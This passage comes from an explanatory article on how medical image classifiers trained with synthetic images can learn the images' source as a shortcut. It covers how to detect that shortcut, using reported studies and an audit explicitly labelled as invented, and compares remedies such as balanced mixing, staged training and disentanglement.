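Heat maps, also called saliency maps, colour the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. They can reveal that a network relies on a ruler or a metal token. But a generation artefact that covers the whole image gives the map no specific location to highlight, and a map centred on a mole does not show whether the network used the mole's shape or the decoder's traces in the same pixels. Weng and colleagues add that different methods can produce competing explanations and that someone has to inspect the maps one by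 one. In Bouaziz and colleagues' examples, the maps often highlighted the chest, as doctors would want, but were harder to interpret for false positives and for patients with many devices.

### When the network encodes the source but does not use it

A network can carry information that has no effect on its diagnosis. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed a way to test whether the information a network carries affects its diagnosis, using the patient's age as the possible shortcut. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and gave each network a second output that predicted age. By changing the strength and sign of that output's training signal, they could increase or decrease the information about age in the features shared by both outputs.

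They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings. For every network, they measured how accurately a probe could recover age and how much the network's error rates varied with age. If error rates varied more in the networks where the probe recovered age more accurately, they concluded that the networks were using age as a shortcut. They did this for three training sets, each with a different gap between the average ages of patients with and without fluid.

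| Training set | Age difference between classes | Correlation of the probe's age error with uneven performance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced by age | close to none | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age produced more even results across patient ages. There is a clear shortcut in the biased set and none in the balanced set.

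How accurately a probe could recover age from a network was a poor guide to how much the network used age. The probe could recover age to within about nine years from networks with either balanced or biased training, but performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

Brown and colleagues also studied a skin classifier that was less sensitive to acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly. But varying how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on the difference in sensitivity, so they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 (p = 0.016) that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays.

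The same design could test reliance on source. The second output would predict whether an image is real or synthetic, and the developer would check whether accuracy on real melanomas changes as the features lose that information. In the mole pool, the second output should be trained only on malignant images, because source and class are so closely correlated across the whole pool that suppressing information about source would also suppress the signs of melanoma. Training more than a hundred networks takes a lot of computation, so this test makes most sense when a paired test is inconclusive.

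### Real patients from elsewhere

Testing on real images from another hospital is the closest substitute for clinical use, and the classifier cannot gain by recognising synthetic images. A poor score has many possible causes, including new scanners and different patients, so the developer should also test the control network on the same images, and test both networks on real images of new patients from the original hospital. If the augmented network does worse than the control at both hospitals, the synthetic images are a likely cause.

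A good score on outside data does not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may be present there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* gives this warning, having found that networks built like those in earlier COVID-19 studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts. Images of real patients are not synthetic, but a scanner or file format can leave traces that resemble generation artefacts and act as the same shortcut.

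### An invented audit

Suppose a developer audits the mole classifier. All the numbers in this example are invented. On the random test split, the classifier has an accuracy of 95% and a sensitivity of 93%. Phi in the provenance table is 0.90, so the association is strong. A source classifier separates real from synthetic melanomas with an AUROC of 0.97, so the source is easy to detect.

The developer then runs the four-cell test, with 100 images per cell, on both the network and a control network trained on duplicates. The table shows the share of images that each network classifies as malignant.

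| Network | Real benign | Synthetic benign | Real malignant | Synthetic malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with synthetic melanomas | 4% | 59% | 58% | 97% |
| Control | 7% | 12% | 66% | 91% |

The sensitivity of 93% came almost entirely from synthetic melanomas. On real ones it is 58% (±10).

The augmented network labels synthetic benign moles "malignant" 55 percentage points more often than real ones, and synthetic melanomas 39 points more often than real ones, an average gap of 47 points. The control network's average gap is 15 points, mostly because the synthetic melanomas are easier to recognise. Training on synthetic images therefore accounts for about 32 points of the augmented network's gap (±10, if the two networks' errors are independent).

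Next, the developer passes images of 100 real benign moles through the generator's encoder and decoder. The average predicted probability of malignancy rises by 0.31 (±0.05) for the augmented network and by 0.03 (±0.02) for the control. The moles are the same and the control's predictions barely change, so the augmented network is relying on traces left by the decoder.

It is less clear that this harms patients at the original hospital. The augmented network's sensitivity to real melanomas is 8 points lower than the control's, with a margin of ±13 points. If the errors are independent, the developer would need about 280 real melanomas for an 8-point gap to exceed its margin. The AUROC on real moles is 0.92 for the augmented network and 0.91 for the control, each ±0.04. The augmented network apparently ranks real moles about as well as the control and differs only in calling fewer of them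 malignant.

A second hospital uses a different camera. Of 200 benign moles there, the augmented network classifies 58 as malignant (29%, ±6) and the control 18 (9%, ±4). The source classifier, which was never trained on images from this camera, labels 80 of the 200 images synthetic, and those 80 include 47 of the augmented network's 58 false alarms. Images from the new camera seem to contain the same cue as the generator's images. The false alarms give the developer good evidence of harm that a test at the original hospital would not have revealed.

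### When no real cases exist

For a very rare or new disease, the developer may have no real images of the disease. Without them, no check can measure the classifier's sensitivity on real patients. The developer can still run paired tests on real healthy images and test the classifier on synthetic healthy ones. These tests can reveal that the classifier relies on whether an image is real or synthetic, but they cannot show that it would recognise a real case.

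A trial run on a similar disease would give some indirect evidence. The developer chooses a disease with plenty of real images, holds out most or all of them, trains the model with synthetic images in their place, and tests it on the held-out images. The generator must not have been trained on the held-out images either. How well the result applies to the original disease depends on how similar the two diseases are, which may be hard to judge.

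Testing on a few real cases is far better than testing on none, but it gives only an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. A classifier that recognised all ten available cases could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 69%.

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far synthetic test images can be trusted to fill the gap. The team trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 on real chest CT slices and compared their performance on three test sets: 71,037 real slices, which served as the reference, 16,761 real slices from other patients, and 71,037 synthetic slices. They scored each subgroup of sex and age with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the phi coefficient between the predicted and true classes.

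The synthetic set ranked the seven subgroups that they could compare in exactly the same order as the reference. The small real set did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.61. But the synthetic scores themselves were often wrong:

| Subgroup size in the small real set | Average error, synthetic set | Average error, small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 slices | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

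Synthetic images gave a better estimate than real ones where real images were scarce, and a worse estimate elsewhere. The team recommends using synthetic images to find the subgroups that need attention, and says the cut-off of 1,500 would need to be reset for each generator.

The comparison probably makes the synthetic set look better than it is, because the generator had trained on roughly 70% of the reference data (62,829 of the 87,798 slices that the team later divided between the two real test sets). The study also covers only one generator and one collection.

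More importantly for the mole classifier, these CT classifiers were trained only on real images, so they could not have learned to associate an image's source with its class. A classifier that has learned to treat synthetic images as diseased would score very well on synthetic cases of the disease. In the invented audit, sensitivity is 97% on synthetic melanomas but 58% on real ones.

### What the FDA asks for

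The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that a company using synthetic data to support an application explain in full how it generated the data and why they are fit for purpose. A provenance table would supply much of the explanation of how the data were generated. The recommendation does not include a specific test for whether they are fit for purpose.

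The draft is more specific about confounding. It warns that a model can learn irrelevant characteristics if, for example, the same instrument imaged all the diseased cases. A class in which nearly all the images come from one generator is confounded in the same way, though the draft does not give this example. The draft also notes that misleading correlations are particularly hard to identify when the same confounders appear in both the development and validation data, as they do when an augmented pool is split at random.

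The FDA asks whether the final test data are independent of the training data, for instance because they come from entirely different clinical sites, and whether developers were prevented from accessing the test data. It also recommends processing test data only in ways that match real use. Developers can therefore use reconstructed or filtered images to diagnose a fault, but should not count them towards the device's reported accuracy.

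These recommendations are not binding and may change. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

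## Preventing the shortcut

A developer can prevent the shortcut by breaking the link between source and class, hiding the source, or training the network to ignore it. Breaking the link is the best first step because it doesn't require knowing what the generator's artefacts look like.

### Give every class the same mix

The simplest remedy is to use the same generator for every class and make the same share of each class synthetic. Babu and colleagues' networks did well on all four combinations of source and class when each class was half real and half synthetic. In the breast scan study, even an incomplete mix of two collections helped.

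The mole pool has 1,000 real benign images and 100 real melanomas, so adding synthetic images in the same proportion would leave the classes as unequal as before. But the developer can control the mix in the training batches instead of in the stored collection.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2023) describe a method called DA-Fusion in *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models*. It starts by making several variants of every real image, ten in most of their experiments. For each variant, it adds noise to the real image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, guided by a prompt. The more noise it adds, the less the variant resembles the original. The diffusion model is the same for all classes, and the team trains only a new "word" for each class to use in the prompt.

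During training, the program fills each place in a batch by picking a real image at random. With probability $1-s$ it uses that image, and with probability $s$ it uses one of the variants. (Trabucco and colleagues write α for $s$, but it is unrelated to the α of Babu and colleagues.) The choice between image and variant does not depend on the class, so

$$P(\text{synthetic}\mid\text{benign}) = P(\text{synthetic}\mid\text{malignant}) = s.$$

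Source and class are therefore independent, however unequal the classes are. The rule does not balance the classes, but it would if the program first picked a class with equal probability and then a real image from that class. With $s$ set to 0.5, each of the four combinations of source and class would then fill a quarter of the places on average. The developer could make ten variants of each melanoma and only one of each benign mole without changing the mix, because the sampling rule determines it.

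Trabucco and colleagues tested DA-Fusion on everyday photographs and on drone images of a weed, with only a few real images per class. Accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary flips and rotations. The gain shrank to at most 5 points when they erased the tested classes from the diffusion model, so part of the gain came from images the model had already seen. The results changed little when they set $s$ to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The experiments do not show that the sampling rule prevents a shortcut, because they did not compare DA-Fusion with a mix of real and synthetic images that differed between classes. The claim that the rule prevents a shortcut follows from the arithmetic, provided that the generator leaves the same traces in every class.

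DA-Fusion's main limitation is that it needs real images of every class. All the synthetic melanomas would be variants of the same 100 lesions, and in 2,000 draws each original melanoma would appear about five times, so a large network might memorise them. The method also preserves any bias in the real images, such as a link between scanner and disease.

### Train on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards

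Qraitem and colleagues proved that adding synthetic images to a biased dataset always leaves class dependent on the combination of subgroup and source (real or synthetic). Their remedy, From Fake to Real, trains the network first on synthetic images, with equal numbers for every combination of class and subgroup, and then on the real ones. All the images in a stage have the same source, so detecting it cannot help the network predict the class.

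In the mole example, the first stage might use 1,000 synthetic benign images and 1,000 synthetic melanomas, and the second stage might use the 1,100 real photographs. Rare-class augmentation could not provide the images for the first stage, because it produces only melanomas. Both classes would also have to come from the same generator.

Qraitem and colleagues tested the method on SpuCo Animals, a set of photographs of small dogs, big dogs, landbirds and waterbirds. Between 95% and 99.9% of the training images in each class had the same kind of background. They compared From Fake to Real with two ways of mixing real and synthetic images. One tops up the rare combinations of animal and background with synthetic images, and the other adds a balanced synthetic set to the real images. All three methods used the same number of synthetic images.

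The table gives accuracy on real test images, averaged over the different strengths of bias. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of animal and background.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Mixed, rare combinations filled up | 59.5% | 75.6% |
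| Mixed, balanced set added | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic first, then real (From Fake to Real) | 72.6% | 83.4% |

From Fake to Real also did best on two face datasets. The team repeated the test on one of them with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. From Fake to Real reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 64.9% and 60.1% for the two mixing methods.

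### Was it the source or the pretraining?

These gains might come from removing the source cue, or simply from giving the network a better starting point before it sees real images.

Training in the reverse order, with real images first and synthetic images second, also keeps the sources apart, so the network cannot use the source in either stage. But worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower than with From Fake to Real, so separating the sources is not enough on its own. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that a network which finishes on synthetic images overfits to them. The reversed order did score about 11 points higher than mixing in a balanced set, which uses the same kinds of images, and removing the source cue could explain this difference. However, both scores varied by more than 5 points between runs.

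An experiment on smiling faces shows that pretraining on synthetic images helps for reasons other than removing a source cue. Without synthetic images, worst-group accuracy was 58.9%. Pretraining the network on synthetic faces with the same link between sex and smiling as the real ones raised it to 69.6%, and pretraining on balanced synthetic faces raised it to 82.3%. The first gain cannot come from removing a source cue, because the comparison network saw no synthetic images, or from better balance, because those synthetic faces were no more balanced than the real ones.

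The team also damaged the synthetic images with blur, noise and coarse pixels. This should make the images easier to recognise as synthetic, and so more harmful when mixed with real ones. The two mixing methods lost an average of 7.0 and 7.3 points of worst-group accuracy, and From Fake to Real lost 5.6. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to be convincing, given how much the scores varied. The network may also have already recognised the undamaged images as synthetic easily enough.

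The most direct evidence is visual. When Qraitem and colleagues plotted the networks' features in two dimensions, real and synthetic images formed separate clusters after mixed training and lay closer together after the staged training of From Fake to Real. The mixed networks therefore encoded whether an image was real or synthetic, but a network can encode something without using it, as Brown and colleagues found with age. Saliency maps are more suggestive of use, although they cover only a few selected pictures. On some synthetic dogs, the mixed networks responded to the generator's mistakes, such as a paw with three toes, while the network trained in stages responded to the rest of the dog.

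Qraitem and colleagues could have run a stronger test by reporting accuracy on real landbirds on water and on synthetic landbirds on land. Filling up the rare combinations makes most landbirds on water synthetic, while most landbirds on land are real, so a network that used background and source together would fail on both of these groups. They also measured worst-group accuracy on synthetic images, where it was 68.7% for this method, but their table does not name the worst group. Another useful control would replace the synthetic images with extra real ones and compare staged with mixed training again. Any remaining advantage could not be due to the source.

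### Generators fine-tuned on the training images

In a later study, *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) modified both stages. They fine-tuned the generator on the training images so that its output looked more like them. In the second stage, they retrained only the network's last layer on real images, because retraining the whole network on biased data can bring the bias back.

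They tested this on birds with misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds), on hair colour in celebrity photographs where it was linked to sex (CelebA), and on the sex of people in photographs where it was linked to age (UTKFace). These are the worst-group accuracies when 99.9% of the training images followed the misleading pattern:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 29.0% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
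| From Fake to Real, as re-run by Basu and colleagues | 57.3% | 22.8% | 55.0% |
| Standard generator, last layer retrained | 69.9% | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| Best fine-tuned generators on average, last layer retrained | 84.2% | 81.8% | 60.5% |

From Fake to Real did worse on CelebA than training on real images alone. This does not directly contradict the original results, because Qraitem and colleagues used a different task, detecting smiles, and chose the learning rate separately for each dataset and strength of bias. But it suggests that the method depends on careful tuning, which requires validation images from the rare groups.

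The fine-tuned generators did not help on UTKFace. At this level of bias, the rare groups had too few images to train on, so Basu and colleagues made synthetic images of these groups with generators fine-tuned on the common groups. For example, they made images of blond men with a generator trained on blond women. On UTKFace, many of the synthetic images were irrelevant or unlike the real photographs. A medical developer who made diseased images with a generator trained on healthy ones would run the same risk, and the mistakes would be harder to see.

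Basu and colleagues did not compare staged with mixed training or test whether their networks used the source. Their results suggest that balanced synthetic pretraining is useful in itself, since before the last step the network learned the task almost entirely from synthetic images. Neither they nor Qraitem and colleagues tested medical images.

### Hide the source

The easiest way to hide whether an image is real or synthetic is to put both kinds through the same cropping, resizing, rounding of grey levels and compression. Traces of earlier processing can survive even when the final formats match, so if the real images were once JPEG files, the developer should also apply JPEG compression to the synthetic ones at a similar quality.

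Researchers who build detectors of fake images, by contrast, want a network to learn only generation artefacts, so they have to remove every other difference between real and synthetic images. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues did this with B-Free, the method they describe in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. They passed each of 51,517 real photographs through Stable Diffusion with an instruction to change nothing. The copies had the same content as the originals, so the remaining differences came from the generator.

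A medical developer could borrow this design to hide the artefacts. If every real mole photograph went through the same generator as the synthetic melanomas, benign images would carry its traces too. Suppose the developer adds one regenerated copy of each real photograph to the pool:

| | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Without the generator's traces | 1,000 | 100 |
| With the generator's traces | 1,000 | 1,000 |

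The traces no longer indicate melanoma, and phi falls from 0.90 to 0.41. The remaining association comes from the original shortage of real melanomas, which the developer could correct by sampling the four combinations equally. The developer could instead train only on regenerated copies and synthetic images, which would remove the contrast. But the network would then never have seen an untouched photograph, so the clinic would have to pass every patient's image through the generator too.

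Passing a real image through only the encoder and decoder changes it less than full regeneration does, but doesn't reproduce every generation artefact. Guillaro and colleagues found that the diffusion steps leave further differences at lower frequencies, which a network could still use to separate decoded real images from fully synthetic ones. Full regeneration matches the synthetic images more closely but is more likely to alter the anatomy. It also doesn't correct a lack of variety among the synthetic melanomas.

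Filtering removes suspected artefacts and does not require a generator. Removing everything above 0.25 cycles per pixel, for example, would erase many periodic peaks and most of the difference in scanner noise. It would also weaken any detail about two pixels wide or less, which could include a speck of calcium in a mammogram or the fine border of a mole. Adding the same random noise to all images would partly hide a lack of scanner noise, but would also hide faint lesions.

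Neither compression nor resizing is likely to hide the source completely. Shahriyar and colleagues' probe still separated most real and synthetic X-rays after either step. Guillaro and colleagues' best detector, trained on deliberately degraded images, was about 92% accurate on everyday pictures that had circulated online for many days. A developer who relies on processing should therefore check whether a new source classifier trained on the processed images can still tell real from synthetic, and whether a diagnostic network trained on processed real images does as well as one trained on the originals. None of these studies tested whether hiding the source improves a medical classifier.

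### Train the network to ignore the source

The remaining remedies accept that the network can detect the source and change how it learns or makes its predictions.

**Group-robust training** gives more weight to groups of images on which the network does badly. Qraitem and colleagues tried several such methods on mixed real and synthetic images, defining groups by both subgroup and source (real or synthetic). For training with an added balanced set, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.6% to 69.0%, averaged over their three datasets. This is one of the few tests of a remedy that targets differences in source, but the methods also corrected the original bias towards backgrounds or sex, so correcting for source may account for only part of the gain. From Fake to Real reached 70.3% without these methods, and about 3 points more when combined with group weighting or resampling.

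These methods need enough images in every group. In Basu and colleagues' tests, Group DRO, one of the best known, had a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on the standard version of Waterbirds but only 23.5% when 99.9% of the images followed the misleading pattern. The mole pool has no synthetic benign images, so no weighting can make up for the missing group.

**Feature disentanglement** divides the network's internal description of an image into a part for the disease and a part for the misleading cue. Müller and Berens used networks that reduce each image to four numbers, two for the disease ($z_d$) and two for the cue ($z_c$). A simple classifier predicts the disease from the first pair and another predicts the cue from the second. Training minimises

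$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,D(z_d, z_c),$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They tried three versions of $D$. They also tested an adversarial method, which trains a classifier to detect the cue while training the rest of the network to make it fail, and plain rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations.

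One of their tests is especially relevant to generation artefacts. The task was to find drusen (deposits under the retina) in optical scans of the eye. The team filtered a narrow band of frequencies out of some scans and linked this filtering to drusen in 95% of the training images. The table gives AUROC for this task and their chest X-ray task, on test sets where the link was reversed.

| Method | Fluid around the lungs, cue is sex | Drusen, cue is a missing frequency band |
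|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation as $D$ | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information as $D$ | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Rebalancing accounted for most of the improvement on the chest X-rays, while disentanglement added more on the eye scans. Distance correlation may need rebalancing because disease and cue are related in the biased training set, so a network that represented both correctly would be penalised until rebalancing made them independent. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since mutual information worked well without rebalancing.

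On eye scans with no filtering, the network trained the ordinary way had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning it still ranked patients almost perfectly. These scans are the closest match to a clinic, where every image is real. AUROC does not measure whether the network's threshold had shifted, so the network could still have missed cases of drusen. Drusen also seem to be easy to detect in these scans, and the shortcut might do more damage with a subtler disease.

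Synthetic images suit this method in one respect, because the developer always knows each image's source and can label that source without error. But Müller and Berens used only real images, and 5% of their training images went against the pattern. They did not test a pool in which a combination had no images.

**Gradient guidance** penalises a network for relying on the wrong pixels. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, applied it to photographs in which a generative model had changed the background but left the main object alone. By comparing each photograph before and after editing, they obtained a mask $M$ that is 1 for unchanged pixels and 0 for edited ones. They then added a penalty to the loss,

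$$L_{\text{guidance}} = \left\|(1-M)\odot\nabla_x f_y(x)\right\|^2,$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the network's score for the correct class and the gradient $\nabla_x f_y(x)$ measures how much each pixel affects it. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so only the edited pixels count.

With edited images, adding the penalty raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.4% to 80.7%, but the gains on two other sets of animal photographs were less than one percentage point. The Waterbirds gain probably reflects less reliance on backgrounds. Nagano and colleagues did not test separately for generation artefacts.

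The method does not work for wholly synthetic melanomas, because the generator made every pixel and the mask would exclude the entire image. If the developer used a generator to paint a melanoma onto real skin, the mask would exclude the melanoma, which the network needs. The method would work for a real melanoma with synthetic skin around it, but this adds no variety to the lesions. A diffusion model's decoder can also leave faint traces in the pixels that count as unchanged, where the penalty does not apply.

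**Generative classifiers** replace the usual network with a diffusion model that has learned what each class looks like. To classify an image $x$, the program adds noise $\epsilon$ to it and asks the model to predict that noise, once for each possible class. It chooses the class for which the prediction is best:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\right\|^2.$$

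A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning about other features after it has found an easy cue. Li and colleagues tested this on microscope images of tissue, training on three hospitals and testing on a new one. The generative classifier correctly classified 90.8% of the new hospital's images, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary network. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary network. The difference on CelebA was small, with 69.4% for the generative classifier and 68.9% for an ordinary network trained on equal numbers from each class.

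Li and colleagues say classifying images this way takes too much computation to be practical, because the model has to process each image many times for every class. The method also has a weakness that matters for rare diseases. In a simplified example with artificial data, a generative classifier ignored a misleading cue when the true feature was very consistent, but did worse than an ordinary classifier when the true feature was noisy. The signs of disease are often noisy, while in the mole pool the source matches the class for 95% of images. A trace that covers the whole picture would also affect the prediction error at every pixel, whereas a small lesion would affect only a few. A generative classifier might therefore rely on the source at least as much as an ordinary one, though Li and colleagues did not test synthetic images.

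### Which remedies suit a rare class

| Remedy | Tested on medical images? | Tested against the source cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of sources in every class | Yes, heart ultrasound | Yes |
| DA-Fusion's sampling rule | No | No |
| Synthetic images first, then real | No | Partly, together with another bias |
| Regenerating real images | No | No |
| Group-robust training | No | Partly, together with another bias |
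| Feature disentanglement | Yes, X-rays and eye scans | No |
| Gradient guidance | No | No |
| Generative classifiers | Yes, tissue images | No |

Among the studies described here, only one remedy has a "yes" in both columns of the table, and it is also the easiest to apply. It requires the developer to generate images of the common class, which rare-class augmentation leaves out. Adding synthetic benign images to the mole pool would fill the empty combination. It would also make staged training possible and provide the counterexamples that group-robust training and disentanglement require.

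If there are no real melanomas, no sampling rule can balance the sources, and staged training would end on benign images alone. The developer can still avoid the shortcut by training only on synthetic images of both classes, all made by one generator so that they share the same source, and keeping the real benign moles for testing. On SpuCo Animals, this approach had a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, compared with 72.6% for From Fake to Real, which also used real images of every class in training.
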